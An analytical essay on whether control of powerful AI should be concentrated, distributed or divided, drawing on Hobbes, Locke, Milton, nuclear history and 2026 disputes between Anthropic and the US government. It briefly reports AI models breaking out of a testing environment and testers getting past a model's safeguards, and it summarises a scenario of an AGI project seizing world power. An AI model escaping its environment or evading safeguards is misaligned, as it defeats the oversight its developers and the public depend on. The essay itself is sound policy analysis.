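# Concentrated or distributed power: historical precedents in the debate over who should control AI

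## Who should control powerful AI, and why the argument turns to history

The debate over who should control powerful artificial intelligence is about who should hold and direct the technology, not the engineering methods for keeping an AI system in check. One camp favours giving a single national or international authority exclusive control of the dangerous part. Another favours distribution, in which very many people can obtain and use the technology without permission. A third wants divided power, in which a few holders can each stop the others. All three argue from older disputes, chiefly over monarchy, the printing press and nuclear weapons. Two clashes in 2026 between the US government and the AI company Anthropic made the debate concrete.

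### The Department of War and the limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, in 2024. The terms for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

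Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not oppose military AI. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He told the department he wanted the two limits because Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably and because existing surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans.

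At a meeting on 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called these concerns "understandable" but would not accept a supplier with a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February, after which he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it, an inconsistency that later counted against the department in court.

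Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. A narrower formal designation followed in early March. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only the use of Claude within the department's own contracts.

Some people on opposite sides of this dispute objected to giving the company a veto over military uses. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), stressing the uncertainty that arises when the vendor of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel praised Anthropic's stand in *The most important question nobody's asking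 about AI*, but wrote that as Defense Secretary he would probably have turned the deal down too, because a military cannot give a private company a kill switch. He objected that the government then punished the company for refusing its terms.

The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had stretched a law that Congress wrote to prevent sabotage by adversaries. She added that the department was free to buy its AI elsewhere. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must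 determine" how to balance the risks, as quoted in Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk under the law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

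The two courts also stressed different facts. The appeals court pointed to restrictions inside Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin found that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and that the two disputed limits existed only as written terms. Both accounts can be true, because training can lead a model to refuse a request long after its maker has lost control of it. Someone who worries about vetoes may reasonably worry about such refusals too. However, the refusals that Lin discussed came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which a public health agency had been using.

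The case remains open. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably grant the request. Lin's ruling against the other designation still stands.

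### The June export directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, which had heavy safeguards, went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later a letter from the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either version, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

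Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason was fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would get hold of the models, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the administration now wanted the models locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

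Anthropic wanted access restored and thought the evidence for suspending it was thin. The Amazon technique exposed software flaws that several weaker models could also find, including Kimi K2.7, whose Chinese developer is not bound by American export licences. Anthropic had a good case about that report but a weaker one about its safeguards in general, because testers at Britain's AI Security Institute had broken through them within hours in their own trials and, after two more days, sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects that this order had no transparent statutory process behind it.

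The standoff lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter that stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a return to the status quo. That was true for customers, but the government had gained concessions. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic promised to work with officials on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity, and Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

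The extent of that right is uncertain. Export lawyers doubted that the rules cover a model that customers use over the internet but never receive. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that the letter had not needed review by other departments and that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". S&P Global (2026) reported objections from both parties, including Representative Gregory Meeks's complaint that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies.

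### Three questions about control

"Control" of AI covers three questions: who may build the technology, who may use it, and who decides what it is for. The answers can differ, and control is concentrated in any of these senses when the answer is one actor or very few.

Control of a technology can be concentrated in who builds it, who uses it, or who decides how it is used. A new drilling rig that reaches deep water, in a valley of a hundred farms, could involve any of the three. If only one workshop can make rigs but it sells them to any farm without conditions, only building is concentrated. If every blacksmith can make a rig, but the law allows only one crew to operate them and the farmers vote on where the crew drills, only use is concentrated. If every blacksmith can build rigs and every farm can drill, but a single water warden decides where each well goes and which crops the water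 may feed, only decision-making is concentrated.

The Department of War dispute was about who sets the limits on how a model is used. Nobody denied that Anthropic could build Claude or that the military could use AI. The June directive restricted who could have Anthropic's models, but not what Anthropic could train. Separating these questions makes Anthropic's conduct look less contradictory than its critics suppose, even to someone who disagrees with it. Anthropic accepted a government power to decide who gets a dangerous model, and resisted a government power to set aside the company's limits on what the model is for.

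Answering one question may also leave another unanswered. Dwarkesh argues that if the leading companies refuse to help a government watch its citizens, the government can wait a year or two and run a freely available model that is good enough to monitor camera feeds. Wide distribution would then have taken away the companies' power to block surveillance without giving that power to citizens.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so each model counts as one only briefly. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer may be one of very few companies able to train such a model, but after releasing it, the developer cannot choose who uses it or enforce limits on them. By contrast, Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 because the public had never had a copy.

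The third term, *chokepoint*, means a scarce input or step that every producer needs, such as enriched uranium for some kinds of bomb or advanced chips for frontier models. If every rig in the valley needs a drill bit that only one forge can harden, whoever controls the forge controls rig building without having to inspect the workshops.

### How an argument by analogy works

Neither clash had a close precedent, and officials turned to laws written for other problems. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It wrote one of the two supply-chain statutes after 2010 hearings and reports about foreign tampering with military computer systems. In June, Commerce invoked a power that dates from 2018 and that it had never used before. When no rule was written for the case they face, people tend to look for similar cases.

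An argument of this kind has four parts. The *source case* is the past case that supplies the lesson, and the *target case* is the present one that the speaker wants to settle. The third part is the set of shared features that the speaker picks out. The fourth is the inference, based on those features, that something else that held in the source case will also hold in the target case.

The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus noted that earlier American attempts to restrict software exports, such as the limits on strong encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The analogy suggests that the June directive would fail too, since in both cases the government tried to keep foreigners from getting software that friends and enemies alike find useful.

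The comparison with encryption assumes, without stating it, that people can copy the technology and officials can't recall the copies. That was true of encryption code, which made it hard to contain. But Fable 5 ran on machines that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, and it was gone within hours of the letter, so the analogy fails for models like it. The analogy holds up well for open-weight models, though it doesn't show whether the government was right to try to contain the technology.

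People looking at the same company in the same year compared AI to different things, and the choice of comparison can determine the conclusion about who should control it. Girnus also remarked that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it, and states routinely license munitions. The director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, and others have extended that comparison to Anthropic itself, as a private bomb-maker dictating terms to an army. Dwarkesh prefers the Industrial Revolution, which free societies handled by outlawing particular harmful uses while leaving factories in private hands.

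### The three main precedents

The oldest of the disputes is between monarchy and republic. In January 1649 the English Parliament's leaders executed Charles I, and they abolished the monarchy soon afterwards. Two years later the philosopher Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan*, which argues that only an undivided sovereign can keep the peace. The monarchy returned in 1660, Parliament limited its power with a Bill of Rights in 1689, and in 1787 the framers of the US Constitution split power among branches that could block one another. This precedent is mostly about who decides, since armies, courts and taxes existed under both forms of government and people disagreed over who should direct them and who could stop that person. The majority in the September ruling addressed the same question when it wrote of what "our Republic" leaves to the president.

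The history of printing is mostly about who may use a technology. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450, and over the following century authorities across Europe turned to press licensing, which required printers to get an official's approval before printing anything. In England, Parliament imposed a licensing order in 1643, which John Milton attacked the next year in *Areopagitica*. Parliament passed a Licensing Act in 1662 and let it lapse for good in 1695. Licensing raised other questions too, since a licenser who reads every text also judges what the press is for, and the 1662 act also limited the number of master printers. But the lasting dispute was over whether people needed permission to print.

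Nuclear weapons raise all three questions, which is one reason they come up so often. The United States built the first bombs and dropped two on Japan in August 1945. In 1946 it proposed an international authority to control the dangerous steps of production, but the talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, aimed to halt proliferation, the spread of a weapon or capability to new holders. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Who may build them depends largely on a chokepoint, the supply of enriched uranium and plutonium. The treaty governs who may have them. Each nuclear state decides for itself who can order their use, and in the United States only the president can.

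## The case for a single authority

*The Persians Reject Democracy*, a passage from the Greek historian Herodotus's *Histories*, contains an early defense of rule by one person. It is set in 522 BC, when seven Persian nobles have just overthrown a usurper and are debating what kind of government to set up. Many Greeks doubted that the debate ever happened, but Herodotus insisted that it did.

Otanes spoke first and wanted to hand power to the people. He argued that a king answers to nobody, and that this freedom would corrupt even the worthiest man. Megabyzus agreed about kings but thought a crowd too ignorant to govern, so he proposed a council of the best men. Darius then asked the others to compare each form of government at its best. He said that no council or crowd could outdo the single best man, and that one man could also keep his plans against wrongdoers secret.

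Darius also predicted that oligarchy and democracy would both lead back to monarchy, so he saw no reason to give it up. In an oligarchy, he said, ambitious men compete to lead until their quarrels turn bloody and one of them becomes king. In a democracy, corrupt officials protect one another until a champion of the people puts them down, and the grateful people make him king. The four nobles who had not spoken voted with Darius.

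Darius never answered Otanes's worry about what power does to a good man, and he gave no method for finding the best man. The nobles agreed to crown whoever's horse neighed first after sunrise, and Darius won because his groom rigged the contest. Otanes stood aside on condition that no king would ever rule his family. Roy, in *The Constitutional Debate*, reads the passage as less about pure types of constitution than about accountability, good decisions and stability. Darius's argument has some merit on good decisions and stability.

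### Hobbes's argument in *Leviathan*

Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in the wake of the English civil war. He thought that almost any undivided government was better than none, so his argument did not require the ruler to be the best man.

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal in their power to kill. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others, so nobody is strong enough to feel safe.

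Suppose two farmers live in a valley without law, and each wants only to keep his own land. Neither can be sure what the other wants, and whoever attacks first has the advantage, so each has a reason to attack even though neither wants the other's land. Hobbes calls this distrust "diffidence" and lists it with competition and glory as one of the three main causes of quarrel. By "war" he means a constant readiness to fight as well as the fighting itself. Nobody builds or plants much under such a threat, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". He admits that the whole world has probably never lived like this at once, but he reminds doubters that they lock their doors at night even in a country with laws and officers to enforce them.

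In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people's promises not to attack each other are useless unless someone can enforce them: "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He says a small band is not safe either, because a slightly larger one will beat it. The members of a large crowd hinder each other if everyone follows their own judgement, and an alliance against one enemy breaks up once the enemy has gone. For Hobbes, the only remedy is for everyone to give up the right to govern themselves to one man or one assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same. The ruler makes no promise in return, so the subjects can never say that the ruler has broken the agreement.

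Hobbes thought sovereign power could not be divided. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, he lists the powers a ruler must hold, including control of the army, taxation, the courts and the choice of who examines books before publication. He argued that each is useless without the others, because judges cannot enforce a ruling without soldiers, and soldiers need pay. He blamed the English Civil War on the belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared these powers.

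In Chapter 29, *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes adds that if the law binds the ruler, somebody must be able to judge and punish the ruler. That judge is then the real ruler and needs a judge in turn, without end. Hobbes also warns against rival centres of power inside the state, such as large numbers of corporations, which he compares to worms in a man's entrails, and private men grown too rich through monopolies.

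His strict claim, that divided powers destroy each other, has not held up well. England after 1689 and the United States after 1787 both divided the powers he called inseparable, and both governments lasted, although the Americans fought a civil war in the 1860s. His more modest point, that somebody must be able to settle a dispute before the parties fight, is harder to dismiss.

None of this requires a king, since an assembly could hold the same undivided power. Hobbes preferred a king on practical grounds, which he sets out in chapter 19, *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*:

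- A king's own interest lies closest to the public's, because no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor and weak.
- He can take advice from anyone, in secret and in good time, whereas an assembly hears long speeches from its own members.
- An assembly may reverse today what it decided yesterday because a few members stayed at home.
- A king cannot fall out with himself, but an assembly can split badly enough to start a civil war.

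Hobbes conceded that monarchy has drawbacks. A king can strip a subject of everything to enrich a favourite, which he called "a great and inevitable inconvenience". The crown may pass to a child, and powerful men may then fight over who governs in the child's name. It can be unclear who the heir is, and a king might bequeath the country to a foreigner who oppresses it.

Hobbes argued that assemblies have more favourites to feed than a king does, and that in a crisis they appoint dictators who often keep the power. To the complaint that subjects of an unlimited ruler are miserable, he answered that the worst any government does to its people in general is hardly noticeable compared with a civil war.

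### Locke's reply

John Locke, whose *Second Treatise* appeared four decades later, agreed that people judge badly in their own disputes and that government is the remedy. But in the chapter *Of the State of Nature* he pointed out that "absolute monarchs are but men", so a king should not judge his own disputes either.

Locke, in *Second Treatise of Civil Government*, defines a political society as one whose members can all appeal to a common judge, as two farmers do when they take a boundary dispute to court. If the king seizes a farm, the farmer can appeal only to the king, so the two remain in the state of nature with each other. The farmer is worse off than before he had a king, because he has lost the right to defend himself and faces a man with an army. Locke grants that absolute kings provide courts for quarrels between subjects, but compares this to a man stopping his working animals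 from hurting one another. He writes that people who accepted such a king would be protecting themselves from polecats and foxes while thinking it safe to be "devoured by lions".

Hobbes gave two answers to the objection that a king with unchecked power could abuse it. He argued that any judge placed over the king would be a new king, and that a sensible king looks after his subjects because they make him rich. The second argument holds only as long as the ruler needs his subjects, and powerful AI might remove that need.

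### From one country to the whole world

Hobbes saw that kings face one another like gladiators, with weapons pointed and spies at work. But he did not call for a world ruler. He thought this standoff caused far less misery than lawlessness among individuals, because each king protects his own subjects' industry. Nuclear weapons weakened that argument, since a war between states can now destroy the industry each state protects, and in 1946 American officials proposed international control of atomic energy.

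The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a general form in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxes. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that quietly enforced a few basic rules.

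The main attraction of a singleton is that it can solve problems that many independent powers cannot. States in an arms race face the same problem as the farmers. Every state might prefer that all of them stop, but none can safely stop alone.

Bostrom also thinks that a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because human groups have grown from bands to city-states to nation states. Like Darius's prediction, this is not a reason to want one. Bostrom acknowledges that a bad singleton, unlike a badly run country, would have no better-run rivals to lose people to, learn from or be overtaken by. With good enough surveillance, it might last forever.

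His later paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* asks what would happen if a very destructive technology were easy to make. In its example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb without scarce uranium or plutonium, by running a current through a wire between two panes of glass. A reader's *Notes* on the paper ask whether governments would then have to get rid of glass, wire or electricity.

Hobbes worried that the weakest man could kill the strongest. If AI let even the weakest person destroy a city, and one adult in a million wanted to, a country with 50 million adults would have 50 such people. Punishing them afterwards would not save their victims, so the government would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop them in advance. Any country that refused to do so would endanger the others.

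The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no authority can reliably stop states, and people's motives vary widely. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of the paper, defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

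Bostrom does not claim that the world is vulnerable. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, replied that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, planes or hacking. He also warned against making policy from extreme and unlikely cases, which is a good reason not to build a surveillance state because of a thought experiment. The lack of data is less reassuring, because in Bostrom's example one discovery creates the danger all at once, and no earlier trend would have given warning.

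### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 for a national authority over the most advanced AI. In *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. He wrote that "no startup can handle superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than AGI, and compared leaving it to one with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He thought people who proposed licences and safety standards for AI companies were making a category error.

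The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project. The original, the US government's wartime programme to build the first atomic bombs, cost 0.4% of American output at its peak, which would now be about $100 billion a year.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes Aschenbrenner as a believer in the private sector who would "almost never" call for heavy government involvement in industry. Still, he trusted the government with superintelligence because American checks and balances had lasted for over 200 years, through earlier technological revolutions. He would concentrate the building of AI in one project but leave decisions about it to a government of divided powers, a kind of government Hobbes thought could not hold together. Two centuries is a good record, but it is weaker evidence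 about a president who commands machines that could replace most soldiers and officials, since no president in that time had them.

### Thompson's prediction and Dwarkesh's objections

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, addressed the question in March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on military use. The prediction in his essay, *Anthropic and Alignment*, supports a different conclusion than its recommendations do.

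Thompson bases this prediction on his view that international law is fake, because nobody stands above states to enforce it. He thinks force is what matters, and that some weapons change who can use it. The United States can bomb Iran, but attacking North Korea is much harder because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Amodei himself had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that if AI is that powerful, a company that builds it and keeps the final say over its use is building a potential rival to the American military. He thinks no state would tolerate this, so either the company accepts a subordinate position, or the government destroys it or removes its chief executive. Hobbes similarly saw corporations as a danger to the state, comparing them to worms in a man's entrails.

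Thompson expected the state to insist on supremacy over any single company, but his recommendations were milder. He wanted Anthropic to survive as an American AI champion. He shared its worry about surveillance but wanted elected politicians to deal with it through new laws and stronger oversight. He also did not want the state to be the only one with AI. He favoured open-source AI because a world of closed systems would give their owners enormous power, and because he thought the best defence against AI would be more AI.

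Other writers read the essay in opposite ways. According to Gruber (2026), the journalist Nilay Patel called it "a full-throated case for fascism". Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations, though he complained that Congress was absent from the affair. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, answering those who said that elected leaders should simply have their way, argued that people can care about who has the right to make a decision and still weigh that against its consequences.

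The dispute has not settled Thompson's prediction. Anthropic did not give way and is still in business under Amodei, so neither of the outcomes he described has happened. But he was writing about where AI is heading, and he said that current models do not rival the US military.

Dwarkesh agreed that it is crazy to entrust a technology like AI to private companies, but saw no reason to think the Pentagon or the White House would do better. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons.

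The first is that AI, unlike a single-purpose bomb, has thousands of uses across the economy, much as industrialization did. By Thompson's logic, he argued, governments during the Industrial Revolution could have requisitioned any factory and destroyed any manufacturer that disobeyed. The dangers were real, since industry later produced aerial bombing, chemical weapons and nuclear bombs, but free societies regulated only particular uses.

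This is a strong objection to government control of all AI, but a weaker one to control of its most dangerous part. Dwarkesh's own list includes nuclear weapons, and governments not only made rules about using them but also took control of the materials needed to make them. Someone who accepts the industrial comparison could still want a single authority over a narrow part of AI, if that part can be separated from the rest.

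Dwarkesh's second objection is that several companies can build frontier models. A government that dislikes Anthropic's terms can sign a contract with one of its half a dozen competitors, so it has little excuse to coerce Anthropic. Dwarkesh accepts that this would change if only one company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers. He wrote that it would then be unacceptable for that company to be private. He and Thompson therefore disagree more about whether there will be a sole supplier than about what a state should do with one.

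### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined how a sole supplier might come about. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. The argument has three steps:

1. If developers can make AI reliably follow instructions, the project's leaders must choose whose instructions it follows. By default, they will choose their own.
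2. AGI might then improve AI so quickly that it soon produces superintelligence, while rivals are still far behind.
3. The project could use that lead to automate over 99% of the economy, raise its own army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up.

Whether this would happen depends on how fast the improvement is, how long it lasts and how much the project depends on outsiders. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government starts with far more force and would probably step in. Thompson's prediction is similar. Other countries could restrain a government project by threatening war or cutting off chipmaking equipment.

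Forethought concludes that the possibility strengthens the case for a project run by a coalition of democratic governments, so that if one turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The project would exclude authoritarian states from formal power but promise them large benefits and respect for their sovereignty. One reason for excluding them is that in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of rule by a strongman or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

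Votes would be weighted so that small countries did not get a disproportionate say, and fixed so that no country could gain power by rapidly creating new citizens, human or digital. The arrangement would expire after a set number of years, since people could later design something better with AI's help. Forethought presents these as weakly held suggestions that other considerations might outweigh.

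The coalition would act as a single authority toward the rest of the world but would be divided internally, and Hobbes would have expected it to break into factions. But his own argument for trusting a ruler would also fail in Forethought's scenario. He thought no king could be rich or secure while his subjects were poor and weak. A project that had automated the economy and built its own army would need neither the work nor the military service of the people it governed. Like Locke's farmer, they would have no judge to appeal to, and they would also have lost the bargaining power that came from being useful.

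## The case for wide distribution

In his 1644 pamphlet *Areopagitica*, John Milton told the English Parliament that it should not have the power to choose who examines books before publication, a power Hobbes thought a ruler must never give up. The pamphlet is the best-known argument for letting people use a technology without permission, and many people who want AI to spread widely still reason much as Milton did.

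Parliament's licensing order of June 1643 let searchers seize unlicensed presses, arrest authors and printers, and break down doors if anyone resisted. The same year, church authorities kept Milton from getting a licence for an essay in favour of divorce, according to Bridwell Library's *Milton, Areopagitica*. He responded by writing *Areopagitica*, an attack on licensing, and published it without a licence.

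### Milton's argument

In *Areopagitica*, Milton first traces the licensing of books to the Inquisition, but he concedes that bad people can invent a good thing, so this origin is only a reason to be suspicious of licensing. He then gives four main reasons against it: licensers are fallible, licensing does not stop bad books, people find the truth by contesting error, and people's judgement needs exercise.

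Milton asked how anyone could trust licensers who lack "infallibility and uncorruptedness". He expected them to be worse than most educated people, because reading other people's manuscripts all day is so dull that no capable person would do it for long. He thought even a wise licenser would do harm, because his job is to pass only what people already accept. A new truth often looks odder than a familiar error, so a licenser is especially likely to ban it. Milton had visited Galileo, whom the Inquisition was holding prisoner for his astronomy.

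He also thought licensing was futile, and compared it to a man trying to "pound up the crows by shutting his park gate". Royalists were still printing a weekly attack on Parliament despite the order. To make licensing work, officials would have to check every book already on sale and every import. If they wanted to protect morals, they would have to license songs, dances and village fiddlers too. Enforcement did grow slack under Cromwell.

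Milton's most famous claim is that truth wins a fair fight: "Let her and Falsehood grapple; who ever knew Truth put to the worse". He thought refuting an error suppresses it better than banning it, which only makes it look important. Taken literally, the claim about truth is too optimistic, because people have believed false things for centuries after hearing good arguments against them. But Milton's case only requires that open argument correct errors more often than a licenser would.

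Finally, Milton could not praise "a fugitive and cloistered virtue" that has never met temptation. He calls someone who believes a true doctrine only because his pastor told him to "a heretic in the truth". This objection to licensing would hold even if licensers never made a mistake, so appointing better ones would not answer it.

Milton says that licensing cannot keep out bad books but will deprive the country of good ones. These claims can both be true if honest authors obey the licenser and dishonest ones do not. The same reasoning appears in modern arguments about AI.

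### Milton's exceptions, and the difference between books and tools

Milton did not want to tolerate Catholicism, which he believed would destroy other religions and governments if it could, or anything "impious or evil absolutely". He objected to requiring approval before publication but accepted harsh punishment afterwards. He approved of an earlier rule that printers must register their names, and he recommended "the fire and the executioner" for unregistered books that proved harmful.

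Punishment afterwards works when officials can find the culprit and the community can survive the damage. It would not help in Bostrom's example, in which one of 50 would-be murderers destroys a city.

Milton's claims about contest and exercise are about knowledge. An error does harm by convincing people, so a good reply can undo the harm, but argument cannot undo the harm a virus does. Reading a wicked book may also sharpen a reader's judgement in a way that owning a bomb does not. His claims that licensers are fallible and licensing is futile also apply to tools, because an inspector of drilling rigs can be as stupid or corrupt as an inspector of books, and smugglers can move rigs. But those claims are weaker reasons against licensing when the tool is dangerous. Most governments require officials to approve new medicines before anyone can sell them, even though officials are fallible, because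 otherwise people would learn which medicines are harmful only after patients had taken them.

Milton came close to distinguishing between reading a book and practising what it teaches. He thought God leaves people free to choose among things that "enter into a man, rather than issue out of him". The Bible describes converts of St Paul burning their books of magic, and Milton remarked that these men had "practised the books", while someone else might have read them usefully. A powerful AI model is comparable to those books of magic because anyone can put its knowledge into practice by typing a request.

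### Howard's warning about a new dark age

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, gave the first full statement of the modern case for wide distribution in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). It responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licences to develop them. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

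His argument starts from the fact that a general-purpose model, like a pen or a computer, can always be misused. A government that insists on a guarantee against misuse must therefore withhold the model itself and let the public use it only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company still have the full model and can retrain it, study how it works and use it to build the next one, so their lead over everyone else grows.

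Howard argues that if AI becomes extremely powerful, everyone who wants power will try to get the full model. Some will steal it, and others will spend $100 million or so training their own. Ambitious people will work their way to the top of the companies and agencies in charge. Criminals and rich governments would end up with the full technology, while the law-abiding public would have only the restricted service. As with the licensing Milton opposed, the rules would mostly bind the people least likely to cause trouble.

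Howard compares this to life before the Enlightenment, when most societies kept education and power for an elite. People later took the risk of trusting everyone with schooling and the vote, and he thinks the results justified it. He wants governments to regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. They would punish those who cause harm, make operators disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect that infrastructure better. If AI could help someone make a pathogen on a benchtop DNA printer, for example, Howard would secure the printers. He admits this would be a big job, but it would be smaller than policing the world's computers.

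Howard's argument does not assume that AI is safe. He accepts that licensing would do only modest damage if AI stops improving, so he concentrates on the possibility that AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. This makes his argument a serious reply to the case for a single authority, since Forethought was also worried about insiders who no longer need anyone else.

Giving everyone the same model would not give them equal power, because somebody with 100,000 advanced chips can run far more copies of it than somebody with one. Open weights would prevent a company from having sole access to the model, but the owners of the most computers would still get the most out of it.

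Howard's claim that models "don't do anything themselves" has also become harder to defend. He meant that a model only turns some numbers into others until somebody connects it to something. Developers now routinely do this, and in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). If Howard replied that testing a model counts as using it, then regulating use would mean regulating what developers do before release, which is much of what he wanted to avoid.

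He also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Three years later, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

### LeCun and the printing press

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award (the highest honour in computer science), compares AI to the printing press. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Why the Ottoman empire banned the printing press*, 2024), he credited the press with the Enlightenment, modern science and the end of feudalism. He also blamed it for 200 years of religious conflict in Europe, but doubted that anyone today would call its overall effect bad.

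In June 2026, days after the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's new models, LeCun likened the order to a ban on printing. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said at VivaTech, a Paris trade fair, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He also criticized Anthropic, which had chosen a small group of companies to receive Mythos. Maddyness quotes him as seeing "a great deal of arrogance" in the idea that only a few people can control AI.

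LeCun's best argument concerns bias. In a speech at the United Nations the same month, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he predicted that AI assistants would soon stand between people and nearly all their information. Every assistant has biases, so he thinks a world with a handful of American and Chinese assistants would be as bad for democracy as a world with a handful of newspapers. His remedy is Project Tapestry, in which many countries would train one open model together. Each would keep its own data at home and share only the parameters learned from it, and anyone could then adapt the finished model. Milton's reasoning fits this case well, because access to other sources helps people correct for a slanted one. He had warned Parliament against "an oligarchy of twenty engrossers" who would ration knowledge.

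French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that LeCun extends the printing press comparison to AI in general, arguing that language models spread knowledge rather than generate it. At the United Nations he made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he said models could invent new things "a little bit". That exception is large because attackers use code to break into computers. Willison mentions one model that cut OpenAI's cost of serving its models by 20% and another that designed a chip. A printing press could print instructions for either job but couldn't do the work.

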